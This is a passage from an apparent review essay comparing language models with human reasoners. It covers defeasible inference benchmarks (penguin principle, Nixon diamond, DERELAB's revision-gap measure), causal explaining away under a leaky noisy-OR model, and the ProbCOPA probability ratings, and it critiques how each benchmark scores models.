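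Scoring by the majority answer also penalizes a model for matching the distribution of human answers. In Byrne's problem about the open library, 62 per cent of the students declined to draw the conclusion, so a model that declined in 62 per cent of its runs would score only 62 per cent.

Removing the problems on which people disagree does not solve this. Belief-R required four out of five annotators to agree. If each annotator has a 62 per cent chance of declining the conclusion, the chance that at least four of the five decline it is about 37 per cent. Byrne's problem would therefore probably not have entered the benchmark with her majority's answer, and it would have had a 7 per cent chance of entering with the opposite answer marked as correct. A better test would keep the problems that divide people, publish the share who gave each answer, and compare those shares with a model's answers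 over many runs.

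## Benchmarks of rules with exceptions

Unlike matched experiments, most benchmarks of default rules use answers that their designers fixed in advance, based on a logic or expert agreement, and usually include no human participants. A high score is therefore evidence of human-like reasoning only if people also follow the designers' rules, which they sometimes don't.

Most of the problems use generics, which are sentences such as "birds fly" that state a general rule without a word like "all" or "most". We can't replace a generic with a claim about frequency. Most Canadians are right-handed, but "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true, although only female ducks lay them.

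### Three patterns

Many of the problems derive from a list that the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz published in 1989. Elio and Pelletier (1993) explain in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems* that AI researchers had developed formal systems for default reasoning but could not agree on which conclusions those systems should draw. Lifschitz intended his list to settle what every future system had to get right.

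The penguin principle covers cases like Tweety's, in which two default rules conflict and one is more specific. Tweety is both a bird and a penguin, so he should fly by the rule that birds fly, but not by the rule that penguins don't. The rule about penguins takes precedence because anyone who accepts it has already allowed for the fact that penguins are birds, so the conclusion is that Tweety doesn't fly.

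In the Nixon diamond, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not pacifists, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither group includes all of the other, so neither rule is more specific and there is no reason to prefer either. The expert answer is to conclude nothing about whether Nixon was a pacifist. Some conclusions can survive a conflict like this. If Quakers are doves, Republicans are hawks, and doves and hawks are both politically active, then Nixon was politically active whether he was a dove or a hawk.

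In the last pattern, an exception for one individual should not spread to others. For example, heavy blocks are normally on the table, blocks A and B are heavy, and A is not on the table. A is an exception to the rule, but nothing unusual is known about B, so it follows by default that B is on the table. Adding that B is red should not change this conclusion.

### How 28 models did on the patterns

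Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 20 patterns and based their overall scores on 15 they considered uncontroversial. A typical question was whether one can "defeasibly infer" that David has a tail from "dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog". Claude 3 Opus answered 96.5 per cent correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96 per cent and GPT-4 93.5 per cent. Results were much the same with invented kinds such as "zarpies", so the models were probably not just recalling facts about dogs.

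The middling scores are less impressive than they look, because the right answer is "yes" for 12 of the 15 patterns, and a program that always said yes would score about 80 per cent. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 80.1 per cent and Llama 2 13B scored 79.9. Kirkpatrick and Sterken put chance at 50 per cent, which is correct for random guessing but far too low a baseline for a model that tends to answer yes.

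Problems whose correct answer is "no" are therefore more revealing. On the Nixon diamond, the high-scoring Claude models got more than 80 per cent right, while the GPT-4 models ranged from below 50 per cent to 100 per cent. The strong models all did well when the premises ruled out the conclusion, as when asked whether Tweety flies after reading that he doesn't.

Most of the newer and larger models also handled the problem about the blocks, with some odd exceptions. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o was right only about half the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did significantly worse, although the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 75 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually did not conclude that B was on the table when told that A was not.

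Asking for a chain of thought made many models less accurate. Among the 18 models that scored above 75 per cent when they answered directly, accuracy fell by 11 points on average. More than half of the total fall came from Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and Yi 34B, which lost between 33 and 42 points each. The seven models that had scored above 90 per cent lost about 8 points on average, and both versions of GPT-4o improved. Llama 2 13B had scored no better than a program that always says yes, so its 41-point drop may mean only that writing out reasons made it say yes less often.

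The reasoning texts suggest how better models lost points. Gemini 1.5 Flash was given the premises that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Frank and Henry are hummingbirds, that Frank doesn't drink nectar and that Henry is quick. It wrote that Henry's speed was irrelevant and that he likely drinks nectar. Then it answered no, reasoning that the inference was defeasible and so could be false. But the question asked for an inference that could turn out false. The model made the judgement about Henry that most of us would make, but misapplied the technical term. The choice of term does matter. When Kirkpatrick and Sterken replaced "defeasibly infer" with "reasonably infer" in this type of problem, the models' results under the two wordings correlated at only 0.47.

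### "Birds fly" and "all birds fly"

Kirkpatrick and Sterken also checked whether models treat a generic as a claim about every member of a kind. They asked three versions of the same question, and the table shows the average for all 28 models.

| Premises (and "Chuck is a cat") | Question | Right answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute. | Can we defeasibly infer that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 81% |
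| Cats are cute. | Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | No | 25% |
| All cats are cute. | Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 75% |

The models could answer only yes or no, and they said "yes" about 75 per cent of the time to both questions about deduction. Adding "all" made no difference on average. Either the models read "cats are cute" as "all cats are cute", or many of them said yes whatever the question was. Models that did better on the defeasible version also tended to do worse when asked whether the same conclusion followed deductively, which fits a habit of saying yes.

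*Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) describes a documented tendency in people to confuse generics with statements about "all", and reports signs of it in language models. An expert would mark an answer that reads a generic as "all" wrong, but a comparison with people might count it as a similarity.

In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) took generics that a model accepted, such as "birds fly", mentioned an exception, such as "penguins don't fly", and asked again whether the generic was true. All seven models agreed less often the second time. With abstract rules such as "birds have property P", agreement fell to zero for four of them. Leidinger and colleagues describe this as in line with human reasoning, which is hard to accept because they also point out that people still believe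 that birds fly after hearing about penguins. Rejecting "birds fly" because of penguins means treating it as "all birds fly".

The exception cannot fully explain the drop in agreement, because the models also agreed less often after a supporting example, such as "owls fly", and after an irrelevant remark about garden hoes. Repeating a question can suggest that the first answer was wrong, and this may have influenced the models too.

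### Evidence that strengthens or weakens a conclusion

New information can make a conclusion more or less believable without overturning it. In *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, Allaway and McKeown (2025) tested whether models account for this, using about 95,000 questions built from generics about animals. In one set, the prompt states that cats sleep in trees and that a Wumox is a cat, which supports the conclusion that Wumoxes sleep in trees. The prompt then adds one more piece of information, and the model answers whether the conclusion is now more likely, less likely or unaffected. The table gives the expected answers and the accuracy of two of the 12 models on each type of question.

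| Added information | Expected answer | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards are cats. Leopards sleep in trees. | More likely | 100% | 1% |
| Koalas are not cats. Koalas sleep in trees. | More likely | 94% | 0% |
| Cheetahs are cats. Cheetahs do not sleep in trees. | Less likely | 94% | 78% |
| Dogs are not cats. Dogs do not sleep in trees. | No impact | 0% | 100% |
| Cats sleep in beds. | No impact | 2% | 100% |

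Llama 3 had the best overall score, an F1 of about 0.64, even though it almost never recognized that information was irrelevant. F1 combines recall, the share of questions with a given correct answer that the model gets right, and precision, the share of times the model is right when it gives that answer. Allaway and McKeown averaged F1 over the three possible answers, so ignoring one lowers a model's score. GPT-4 Turbo made the opposite mistake from Llama 3 and labeled nearly all supporting evidence as having no impact.

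Allaway and McKeown conclude that models generally do better when new information strengthens a conclusion than when it weakens it. This is true of eight of the 12 models if we compare the leopard type of question with the cheetah type. The other four, Llama 3.1, Zephyr, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, did better on the cheetah type. But when the supporting evidence came from a different kind of animal, as with the koalas, 11 of the 12 models did worse on it than on weakening evidence. So the models were good at recognizing one particular form of support.

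Scores on the koala questions also depend heavily on who decides the right answer. The expected answer comes from psychological research in which people found an argument stronger when its evidence was more varied. Allaway and McKeown had two language researchers answer 390 of the questions. When the other animal had an invented name, both annotators always answered that it made no difference, which contradicts the official answer. Their answer seems sensible, since an unknown creature sleeping in trees is little evidence about cats. GPT-4 Turbo scored zero on these questions under the official answers and would score 100 per cent under the annotators'. Changing the answers for this group raised the best overall F1 to about 0.70 and put Zephyr in first place instead of Llama 3.

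But GPT-4 Turbo did not resemble the annotators overall. They nearly always said that the leopards made the conclusion more likely, while GPT-4 Turbo hardly ever gave that answer. Two specialists are too few for a human baseline, but this small check still changed which model looked best.

### Changing an answer over a conversation

In all of these tests, the model judges one piece of information at a time. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) instead uses conversations in which facts arrive one after another and the model has to keep its answer up to date. It uses invented names such as "Kitylu" so that a model can't rely on what it has learned about real things. There are 900 conversations, half easy and half hard, with 18,390 questions in total. A third of the conversations use chains of default rules, and the rest use categories that inherit properties from broader categories.

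Suppose that a Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium. A model asked whether this supports the claim that the Zibber is made of titanium should answer yes. If it then reads that the Zibber is an exception to the rule, it should change its answer to no. In the conversations about default rules, the model also has to classify each new fact as strengthening the claim, weakening it or having no effect.

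A program works out the answer after every new fact, so the benchmark needs no human judges, but the correctness of its answers depends on the rules the program follows. The program discards everything that is not on a path from the thing to the property being asked about, then settles the remaining links one at a time, in order. A fact stated directly about the thing overrides anything it would inherit. If two inherited rules conflict, the more specific one overrides the other, as in the penguin principle. If neither is more specific, the answer is "unknown", as in the Nixon diamond.

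Sadhu and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens after a model has answered yes. They compared its accuracy when the next fact supports the claim with its accuracy when the next fact undermines it:

Bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after undermining facts

On default rules, GPT-5.1 was right 97.0 per cent of the time after a supporting fact and 3.5 per cent of the time after an undermining one, a gap of 93.5 percentage points.

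| Model | After support (default rules) | After undermining (default rules) | Gap (default rules) | Gap (inheritance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 4% | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 98% | 31% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87% | 20% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 98% | 38% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 15% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 55% | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 91% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
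| Gemma 4 12B | 95% | 87% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning | 88% | 87% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 95% | 96% | −0.01 | 0.31 |

Reasoning before answering almost removed the gap for Qwen 3 32B. This looks like the reverse of what Kirkpatrick and Sterken found, but their problems take one step and depend on the meaning of "defeasibly infer", whereas these conversations require a model to keep track of many facts. Qwen 3 was also trained to reason at length, unlike the older models that lost points when they reasoned. Reasoning doesn't guarantee a small gap, since GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model and its gap wasn't small.

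Some models also apply exceptions too broadly. In conversations about branching categories, many new facts concern a sibling category and should not affect the answer. In the easy conversations, Llama 3.1 8B switched to a wrong answer after 36 per cent of these irrelevant facts, and Llama 3.1 70B after 15 per cent. GPT-5.1, which had the largest gap, was among the models that switched least often, doing so after fewer than 1 per cent.

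### Saying that evidence weakens a claim and keeping the claim

In 95 per cent of cases, GPT-5-mini correctly answered that an undermining fact weakened the claim, but it gave the right answer about the claim itself in only 20 per cent. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85 and 15 per cent. According to Sadhu and colleagues, such models recognize that the evidence weakens the claim but still answer yes.

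They then tested this interpretation by asking six of the models about the effect of the new fact before asking about the claim. If a model had already understood the effect, the order should not matter. But Gemma 4 31B's accuracy in labelling undermining facts fell from 97 to 26 per cent, and Qwen 3 32B's fell from 80 to 41. These models had apparently used their answer about the claim to work out the effect. The bias gap persisted, and it rose from 0.67 to 0.82 for Qwen 3 32B and from about zero to 0.26 for Gemma 4 26B. The six models did not include GPT-5-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, which had the widest differences between the two questions.

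Another possible explanation for the results is that the models did withdraw the claim but answered "unknown", which the benchmark marks as wrong because it expects "no" after an undermining fact. Yet learning that the Zibber is an exception only removes a reason to think it is made of titanium. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater, and someone might well reply that they no longer know.

GPT-5-mini's other results suggest that this happened often. Sadhu and colleagues found that it kept its first answer on only 2 per cent of the claims whose correct answer changed between the start and end of the exchange, which would be surprising if it usually went on saying "yes" after undermining facts. Its gap also vanished in the inheritance conversations, where the instructions explain when to answer "no" and when to answer "unknown". The instructions for default rules only list the three possible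 answers. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of facts in the default-rule conversations, which may also contribute. Counting how many wrong answers were "yes" and how many were "unknown" would settle the question.

This explanation fits GPT-5.1 less well. It kept its first answer on 43 per cent of the claims whose correct answer had changed, so it probably did often continue to answer yes.

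### Whether this is confirmation bias

Sadhu and colleagues call the gap confirmation bias, a term from psychology for people's tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what they already believe. The benchmark tests only part of this tendency, because the models never choose what information to look for. No people took the test, so nobody knows whether they would show the same gap. They might not, since Byrne's students readily gave up a conclusion once the library's opening hours came up.

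The gap could also arise without any bias in how a model weighs evidence. A program that always repeated its last answer would be right after nearly every supporting fact and wrong after every undermining one, so its gap would be close to 1. A program that always said "yes" would get the same result. The analysis leaves out the cases we would need to rule out a preference for "yes", in which a model has answered "no" and the next fact supports the claim. In those cases, a model with confirmation bias would resist changing its answer, while one that prefers "yes" would change it readily.

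"Failure to revise" would be a safer name for what the benchmark measures, and it would also cover the similar result on Belief-R, where GPT-4 Turbo rarely withdrew conclusions that people gave up. Under either name, the practical worry for an overseer is that a model that decided early on that a system was honest may not revise that judgement when the evidence changes. The remedy would depend on the cause. Clearer answer options might be enough for a model that confuses "no" with "unknown", but they would do little for one that discounts evidence against its earlier conclusion.

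### How people handle exceptions

The few human studies suggest that people don't always give the benchmark answers. Elio and Pelletier gave people problems from Lifschitz's list. Kirkpatrick and Sterken rely on that work when they note that people resist default inferences about individuals such as the three-legged Fido.

More recent experiments looked at what people do when a fact contradicts what they have been told. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave participants everyday rules, such as that worried people find it difficult to concentrate. Participants might then learn that someone was worried but had no difficulty concentrating. To make sense of this, they could doubt that the person was worried or change the rule.

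In the first experiment, 62 people explained nine such contradictions in their own words. Of the classifiable explanations, 83 per cent changed or rejected the rule, for instance by suggesting that some people have good ways of coping with worry. In the second, another 60 people read an explanation from a source described as trustworthy and then said what they would believe. Of their revisions, 86 per cent went beyond changing a fact, and most of these altered or dropped a rule. This high figure is less surprising given that all the explanations they read described something that stops the rule from applying.

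The third experiment is the most relevant to the problem about the blocks. Vasileiou and colleagues replaced each general rule with separate statements about particular cases, so that participants could change one and leave the others alone. Even so, 67 per cent of the revisions changed more than was necessary. In the simplest problems, where one change would have been enough, people made 2.1 on average. This suggests that they let an exception in one case affect their beliefs about others, although the explanation they had again read may have encouraged them to.

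Whether an exception should extend to other objects depends on the reason for it. If block A is off the table because it cracked, block B is probably still there, but if somebody is clearing the table, B has probably gone too. The benchmark gives no reason for A's absence and assumes that it has nothing to do with B, so it counts Gemini 1.5 Pro's reluctance to conclude that B is on the table as an error. But people given a contradiction tend to look for a reason, and some of them might have been reluctant too.

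## Numerical judgements about causes and effects

Two people can both say that rain probably explains the wet grass, even if one is nearly certain and the other only leans that way. Yes-or-no questions miss this difference, so some researchers ask people and models for a number from 0 to 100. Numbers also show how much a belief changes after a new fact, for example when someone who inferred rain from her wet lawn remembers that the sprinkler was on.

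### Two causes of one effect

The lawn example is a collider, a causal structure in which two independent causes can each produce the same effect. It is drawn as C1 → E ← C2, where C1 is the rain, C2 is the sprinkler and E is the wet grass.

Researchers often describe this structure with a formula called the leaky noisy-OR:

P(E | C1, C2) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m1)^C1 × (1 − m2)^C2

On the right-hand side, C1 and C2 are each 1 when that cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The strengths m1 and m2 are the probabilities that each cause, when present, produces the effect. The leak, b, is the probability that the effect occurs when neither stated cause is present. For the lawn, it covers dew, a burst pipe and any other unmentioned cause. The formula multiplies the probabilities that the two stated causes and the leak each fail to wet the grass, then subtracts the product from 1. An absent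 cause doesn't change the result because its term is raised to the power of 0, which makes it 1.

Suppose that it rains on 20 per cent of nights, that the sprinkler independently runs on 20 per cent of nights, that each wets the grass 80 per cent of the time, and that the leak is 0.1. After rain alone, the grass is wet with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82. After rain and the sprinkler it is wet with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964, and after neither with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of rain for someone who has seen the wet grass and checked the sprinkler:

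P(rain | wet, sprinkler off) = 0.2 × 0.82 / (0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

P(rain | wet, sprinkler on) = 0.2 × 0.964 / (0.2 × 0.964 + 0.8 × 0.82) = 0.23

Someone who has seen the wet grass but knows nothing about the sprinkler should put the probability of rain at 0.47. Learning that the sprinkler ran lowers this to 0.23, almost back to the 0.2 they started from. This drop is explaining away. Learning that the sprinkler stayed off raises the probability to 0.67, because rain is then the only stated cause left. Researchers often measure explaining away by the whole gap between the last two figures, which here is 0.44:

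Explaining away = P(C1 | E, not-C2) − P(C1 | E, C2)

The size of the gap depends heavily on the leak. The table keeps everything else the same.

| Leak | Rain, if only the wet grass is known | Rain, if the sprinkler was off | Rain, if the sprinkler was on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

With a leak of 0.5, the grass is wet half the time even without rain or the sprinkler. Wet grass is then weak evidence of rain, and ruling out the sprinkler makes rain only slightly more probable, because many other things could have wet the grass. Someone who hardly explains away may therefore be reasoning well and allowing for causes that nobody mentioned, as an overseer might when a suspicious log could have many innocent causes.

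A second property of the collider holds whatever the leak. Before anyone has looked at the grass, news that the sprinkler ran should not change the probability of rain, which stays at 0.2. Researchers call it a Markov violation when someone treats one cause as evidence about the other at this stage, and they measure it like this:

Markov violation = | P(C1 | C2) − P(C1 | not-C2) |

The result should be zero if the causes are independent. If a sensor switches the sprinkler off when it rains, the causes are not independent, and learning that the sprinkler ran is good evidence that it did not rain that night.

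### What people do

In *Failures of explaining away and screening off* (2017), Rehder and Waldmann compared people who read a description of a causal system with people who saw examples of it. The studies of language models use only the data from the people who read descriptions, 48 undergraduates at New York University. The descriptions were about the economy, the weather or society. In one of them, high urbanization causes high socio-economic mobility because big cities offer opportunities, and low interest in religion also causes it because people without religious restraint pursue wealth. The experimenters tested the students on the description and kept a diagram of it on the screen. The students then answered 11 questions by moving a slider between 0 and 100.

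Three questions were about how likely the effect was given one or both causes, and two were about how likely one cause was given the other. The remaining six were about how likely a cause was when the effect was present or absent and the other cause was present, absent or unknown.

The students rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present, as they should. But they explained away only weakly. When the effect was present, they rated a cause about 10 points higher if the other cause was absent than if it was present. They also made Markov violations, rating a cause as more likely when the other was present. Rehder and Waldmann call this pattern the rich-get-richer principle. The students were probably not drawing on what they knew about cities and religion, because the experimenters varied the direction of each variable (some students read that high urbanization causes low mobility,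 for example) and this made no significant difference to the answers.

Unmentioned causes seem to explain much, but not all, of why the students explained away so weakly. Dettki (2025), in the thesis *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, fitted the leaky noisy-OR to the students' answers. The best fit had a leak of 0.24, a strength of 0.63 for both causes, and a prior probability of 0.53 for each cause. Putting these values into the formula gives a gap of 0.19. With the same strength and prior but no leak, the gap would be 0.39. The leak therefore accounts for about two thirds of the difference between 0.39 and the 0.10 that the students showed. This is a rough estimate, since the fitted leak depends on all 11 answers and on the choice of formula. If unmentioned causes act independently of the two stated causes, they cannot explain the Markov violations.

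A single habit might explain both. According to a theory called the mutation sampler, people judge probabilities by imagining a few concrete cases. They start with a case in which everything is present or everything is absent, then change one thing at a time. Someone who stops after a few changes has mostly imagined cases in which the two causes are both present or both absent, so the causes will seem linked. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) found that this theory fitted the students' answers slightly better than an ordinary causal model did. The theory scored 113.0 and the causal model 114.4 on a measure that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better.

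The slider may also have made every gap look smaller, because it started at 50 and some students may not have bothered to move it far.

### Why the questions have no single right answer

Nobody told the students how common urbanized societies are, how often urbanization leads to mobility, or what else might lead to it. A reader who assumes a leak (the probability that other causes produce mobility) of 0.1 and one who assumes 0.5 will give quite different answers, and both can be right given what they assume. Other tests, such as the CLADDER benchmark, state all the probabilities, so each question has one correct answer. But those questions require a college course in statistics, and they test calculation rather than what someone assumes when the probabilities are missing.

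Researchers can still check whether the answers are consistent with one another. Dettki fitted the formula to the answers to ten of the eleven questions, used it to predict the answers to the other one, and repeated this for each question. The predictions accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the students' answers, so the students were not answering haphazardly. When the models answered directly, the figure was above 99 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28 per cent for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

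Even the direction of explaining away depends on the assumption that each cause can produce the effect without the other. Suppose a safe normally opens only if two people turn their keys. If we find it open and learn that one key was turned, we should become more confident that the other was too. The experimenters ruled out this possibility by telling the students that each cause works independently.

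### How models compare with people

In the first study, Dettki and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro the same stories and questions. They compared the answers using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two reasoners put all their answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o both reached 0.63, GPT-3.5 reached 0.46 and Gemini Pro reached 0.37.

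GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did the opposite, rating a cause as more likely when both the other cause and the effect were present. They also had larger Markov violations than people. Claude came closest to treating the causes as independent. GPT-4o had a small violation in the other direction, rating a cause as slightly less likely when the other was present, even when the effect had not been observed. The mutation sampler improved the fit a lot for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, hardly at all for Claude and not at all for GPT-4o.

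The four models also seemed to draw more on their knowledge of the subject than the students did. When Dettki and colleagues fitted a separate strength for each cause, on a scale from −3 to 3, the two strengths differed by 0.12 for the average student and by at least 0.45 for every model. The models apparently treated one of the two causes as stronger, although the stories gave no strengths.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) repeated the comparison with more than 20 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. When the models answered directly, their correlations with people ranged from 0.34 to 0.85. Most models explained away much more strongly than the students and treated the causes as independent. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) reports results for about 30 model settings, including GPT-5 models at several levels of reasoning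 effort. The model explained away in 27 of these settings, did so more than people in 24, and committed Markov violations in eight.

Spearman correlation compares only the order of answers, not the size of the differences between them, so even the best models, with a correlation of 0.85, may reason differently from people. If people rate a cause at 70 in one case and 60 in another, a model that answers 100 and 50 has put the two cases in the same order. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest correlations with people, yet the values that best fit its answers imply a gap of about 0.51, five times the students' gap. Dettki suggests that variation in the students' answers prevents any model from scoring much above 0.85. Comparing one half of the students with the other half would test this.

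### Reliance on the stated causes

The fitted values also suggest how far each model relies on the causes in the story. Dettki and colleagues subtract the leak from the average strength of the two causes. The result is close to 1 for a reasoner who assumes that the stated causes always work and that nothing else produces the effect. It falls as the reasoner allows for stated causes failing or other causes producing the effect. The table uses values from Dettki's thesis for models that answered directly.

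| | Leak | Strength | Prior | Strength minus leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| People | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.22 |

Most models rely on the stated causes more than people do, but the difference varies a lot, even among strong models. Claude Opus 4, for example, scores closer to the students than to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A few older or smaller models score lower than people, and GPT-3.5 has a negative score because its leak is larger than its strengths.

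If a reasoner applies these values to the wet lawn and learns that the sprinkler was off, the probability that it rained is over 99 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro's values and 77 per cent with the students'. If the lawn was wet because a pipe burst on a dry night, a reasoner using Gemini's values would be almost certain of the wrong explanation. This is an example of van Fraassen's "best of a bad lot" problem, because setting the leak to zero amounts to assuming that the true explanation is already on the list.

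A low leak is not always a mistake. The students and the models were told to assume a world that works as described, but not whether to consider other causes. Ignoring anything the description omits is sensible in a puzzle but would be unwise for a doctor or a detective. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that people and models may have interpreted the instructions differently. They could test this by telling both groups that other causes exist, or that none do, and checking whether the leak changes. A model whose leak rose when it was told of other causes would be much less worrying than one whose leak stayed near zero.

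### Chain of thought, meaningless names and irrelevant text

Asking for a chain of thought mainly helped the models that had done badly without one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's correlation with people rose from 0.34 to 0.85, level with the best models. Its fitted leak fell by about 0.35 and its strengths rose by the same amount. The lowest correlation among the models rose to 0.69, while the highest hardly changed. With a chain of thought, every model explained away at least a little, though the effect weakened slightly in some models that had already shown it strongly, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. Most of the Markov violations also shrank, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's grew.

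To test how much the models depended on familiar subjects, Dettki and colleagues replaced the names of the variables with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". Most models' answers changed little, but some changed a great deal. With the original stories, GPT-4's answers implied strengths of 0.13 for one cause and 0.90 for the other, and predictions from ten questions accounted for only 63 per cent of the variation in the eleventh. With meaningless names, both strengths were 0.81 and the predictions accounted for 93 per cent. GPT-4's knowledge of the subject had apparently made it follow the description less closely. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figure fell from 69 per cent to 37 when the names were replaced.

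Irrelevant text impaired the models' judgements more. The researchers added either meaningless filler or sentences from another story, such as a remark about society in a description of the weather. Many models then explained away less, and Markov violations became more common, though they were still smaller than people's. Chain-of-thought prompting largely reversed these effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave much the same pattern of answers in all eight combinations of story, added text and prompting.

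Dettki's tables contain one exception to the benefits of a chain of thought. On problems with both meaningless names and irrelevant text, a chain of thought raised the fitted leak of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 by more than 0.8. Leaks that high would mean that the models expected the effect almost regardless of its causes. The jump is so large that the raw answers are worth reading before drawing any conclusion about how these models reason.

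Only models answered the versions with meaningless names or irrelevant text. These changes affect some models, but we don't know whether they would affect people more or less. A student who has to keep "u8jzPde0Ig" and "xLd6GncfBA" apart might well do worse than any of the models.

The human baseline is also narrow because the students only read about the causes. Rehder and Waldmann, and Rottman and Hastie (2015) in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, studied how people judge causes after learning about them from experience. Someone who has watched a lawn for a year has some idea of how often it is wet for no obvious reason (the leak), which a reader has to guess from a paragraph of text. None of the model studies compares models with people who learned from experience.

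### Ratings of everyday predictions

Collider problems are artificial, and the students knew little about the topics. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) instead tested predictions about everyday events. Its dataset, ProbCOPA, has 210 items, each stating a situation and a possible effect. One item pairs a drought in the region with the crops dying, and another pairs the same drought with the water becoming contaminated. The items come from COPA, an older benchmark in which the reader picks the more plausible of two alternatives. The researchers split each question into two items, one for each alternative.

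COPA also has questions about causes, but Kamath and colleagues left these out of ProbCOPA because people's estimates of a cause's likelihood are known to be complicated. The dataset therefore tests defeasible predictions from cause to effect, not abduction.

The 328 participants were native English speakers from Britain, the United States and Canada. They practised on five examples with feedback and then each rated up to 30 items on a slider from 0 to 100. A guide beside the slider labelled the numbers, for example 50 as a totally even chance and 85 to 94 as highly likely. Each item received 25 to 30 ratings.

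People used the whole scale, with ratings clustered near the bottom, middle and top and many in between. They agreed most about items they found very likely or very unlikely. For every item with a median rating near 50, ratings varied widely but around a single peak, so people were probably not reading the sentence in two different ways. The average ratings were very stable. When 30 new participants rated 30 of the items, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the original ones.

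Kamath and colleagues then asked eight reasoning models (Gemini 3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4.1 Fast) to rate each of the same items 30 times, with the same guide to the scale. The models' ratings were close to people's for the very likely and very unlikely effects, but they were rarely in the middle of the scale, even though the models' written reasoning usually considered other possible outcomes. GPT-5 gave middle ratings most often, but even it rarely gave ratings near 50.

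The models' ratings also varied much less between runs than human ratings did between people. On each of the 210 items, Gemini 3's 30 ratings were less spread out than the human ratings. In a separate trial, Claude Opus 4.6 typically gave the same number all 30 times. Kamath and colleagues left Claude out of the main comparison because it almost never returned any reasoning, which they could not explain.

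They tried several ways to make the models' ratings more varied, using the 30 items they had given to the second group of people. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not work because some models began to produce endless strings of random text before their ratings varied as much as people's. Asking a model to answer as a particular person, such as a 58-year-old factory worker in Detroit, had little effect. Giving the models more or less room to reason never changed the median rating of an item significantly. By contrast, a chain of thought had a large effect on some models in the collider studies, but those were mostly small or older models that had been answering without any reasoning.

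Pooling the answers of all eight models brought the spread of ratings closer to that of the human ratings, but a second group of people matched it more closely.

The models may give few middling ratings partly because the items came from COPA, a 2011 benchmark that most of them have probably seen in training. Each original COPA question had one right and one wrong alternative, so a model that had learned the answers might rate the right one high and the other low. Kamath and colleagues doubt that the models were repeating a learned task, because the new ratings don't correspond to the old answers, but they accept that familiar sentences could have influenced the results. New items written in the same style would settle whether they did. It is also uncertain how well a model's written rating reflects its internal probabilities, which developers do not make available for most of these models.

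### Whether many answers from one model are like answers from many people

The narrow spread is harder to interpret than the missing middle. Because people differ from one another and each person also wavers, the variance of 30 people's ratings (the usual statistical measure of their spread) has two parts:

variance of the ratings = variance between people's settled opinions + average variance within a person

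Running one model 30 times is like asking one person 30 times, so it mainly measures how much a single respondent's answers waver. Suppose that people's settled opinions about an item range from 30 to 80, and that each person's ratings waver by about 5 points. A model that perfectly imitated a person whose settled opinion was 60 would give ratings between about 55 and 65. These ratings would vary far less than the group's, even though they would vary as much as any one person's.

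ProbCOPA cannot separate differences between people from variation within one person, because each participant rated an item only once and the follow-up experiments used new participants. If Kamath and colleagues had asked the same people again a few weeks later, they could have compared a model's variation with that of a single person. The models might then turn out to vary about as much as one person does, or they might still be unusually consistent.

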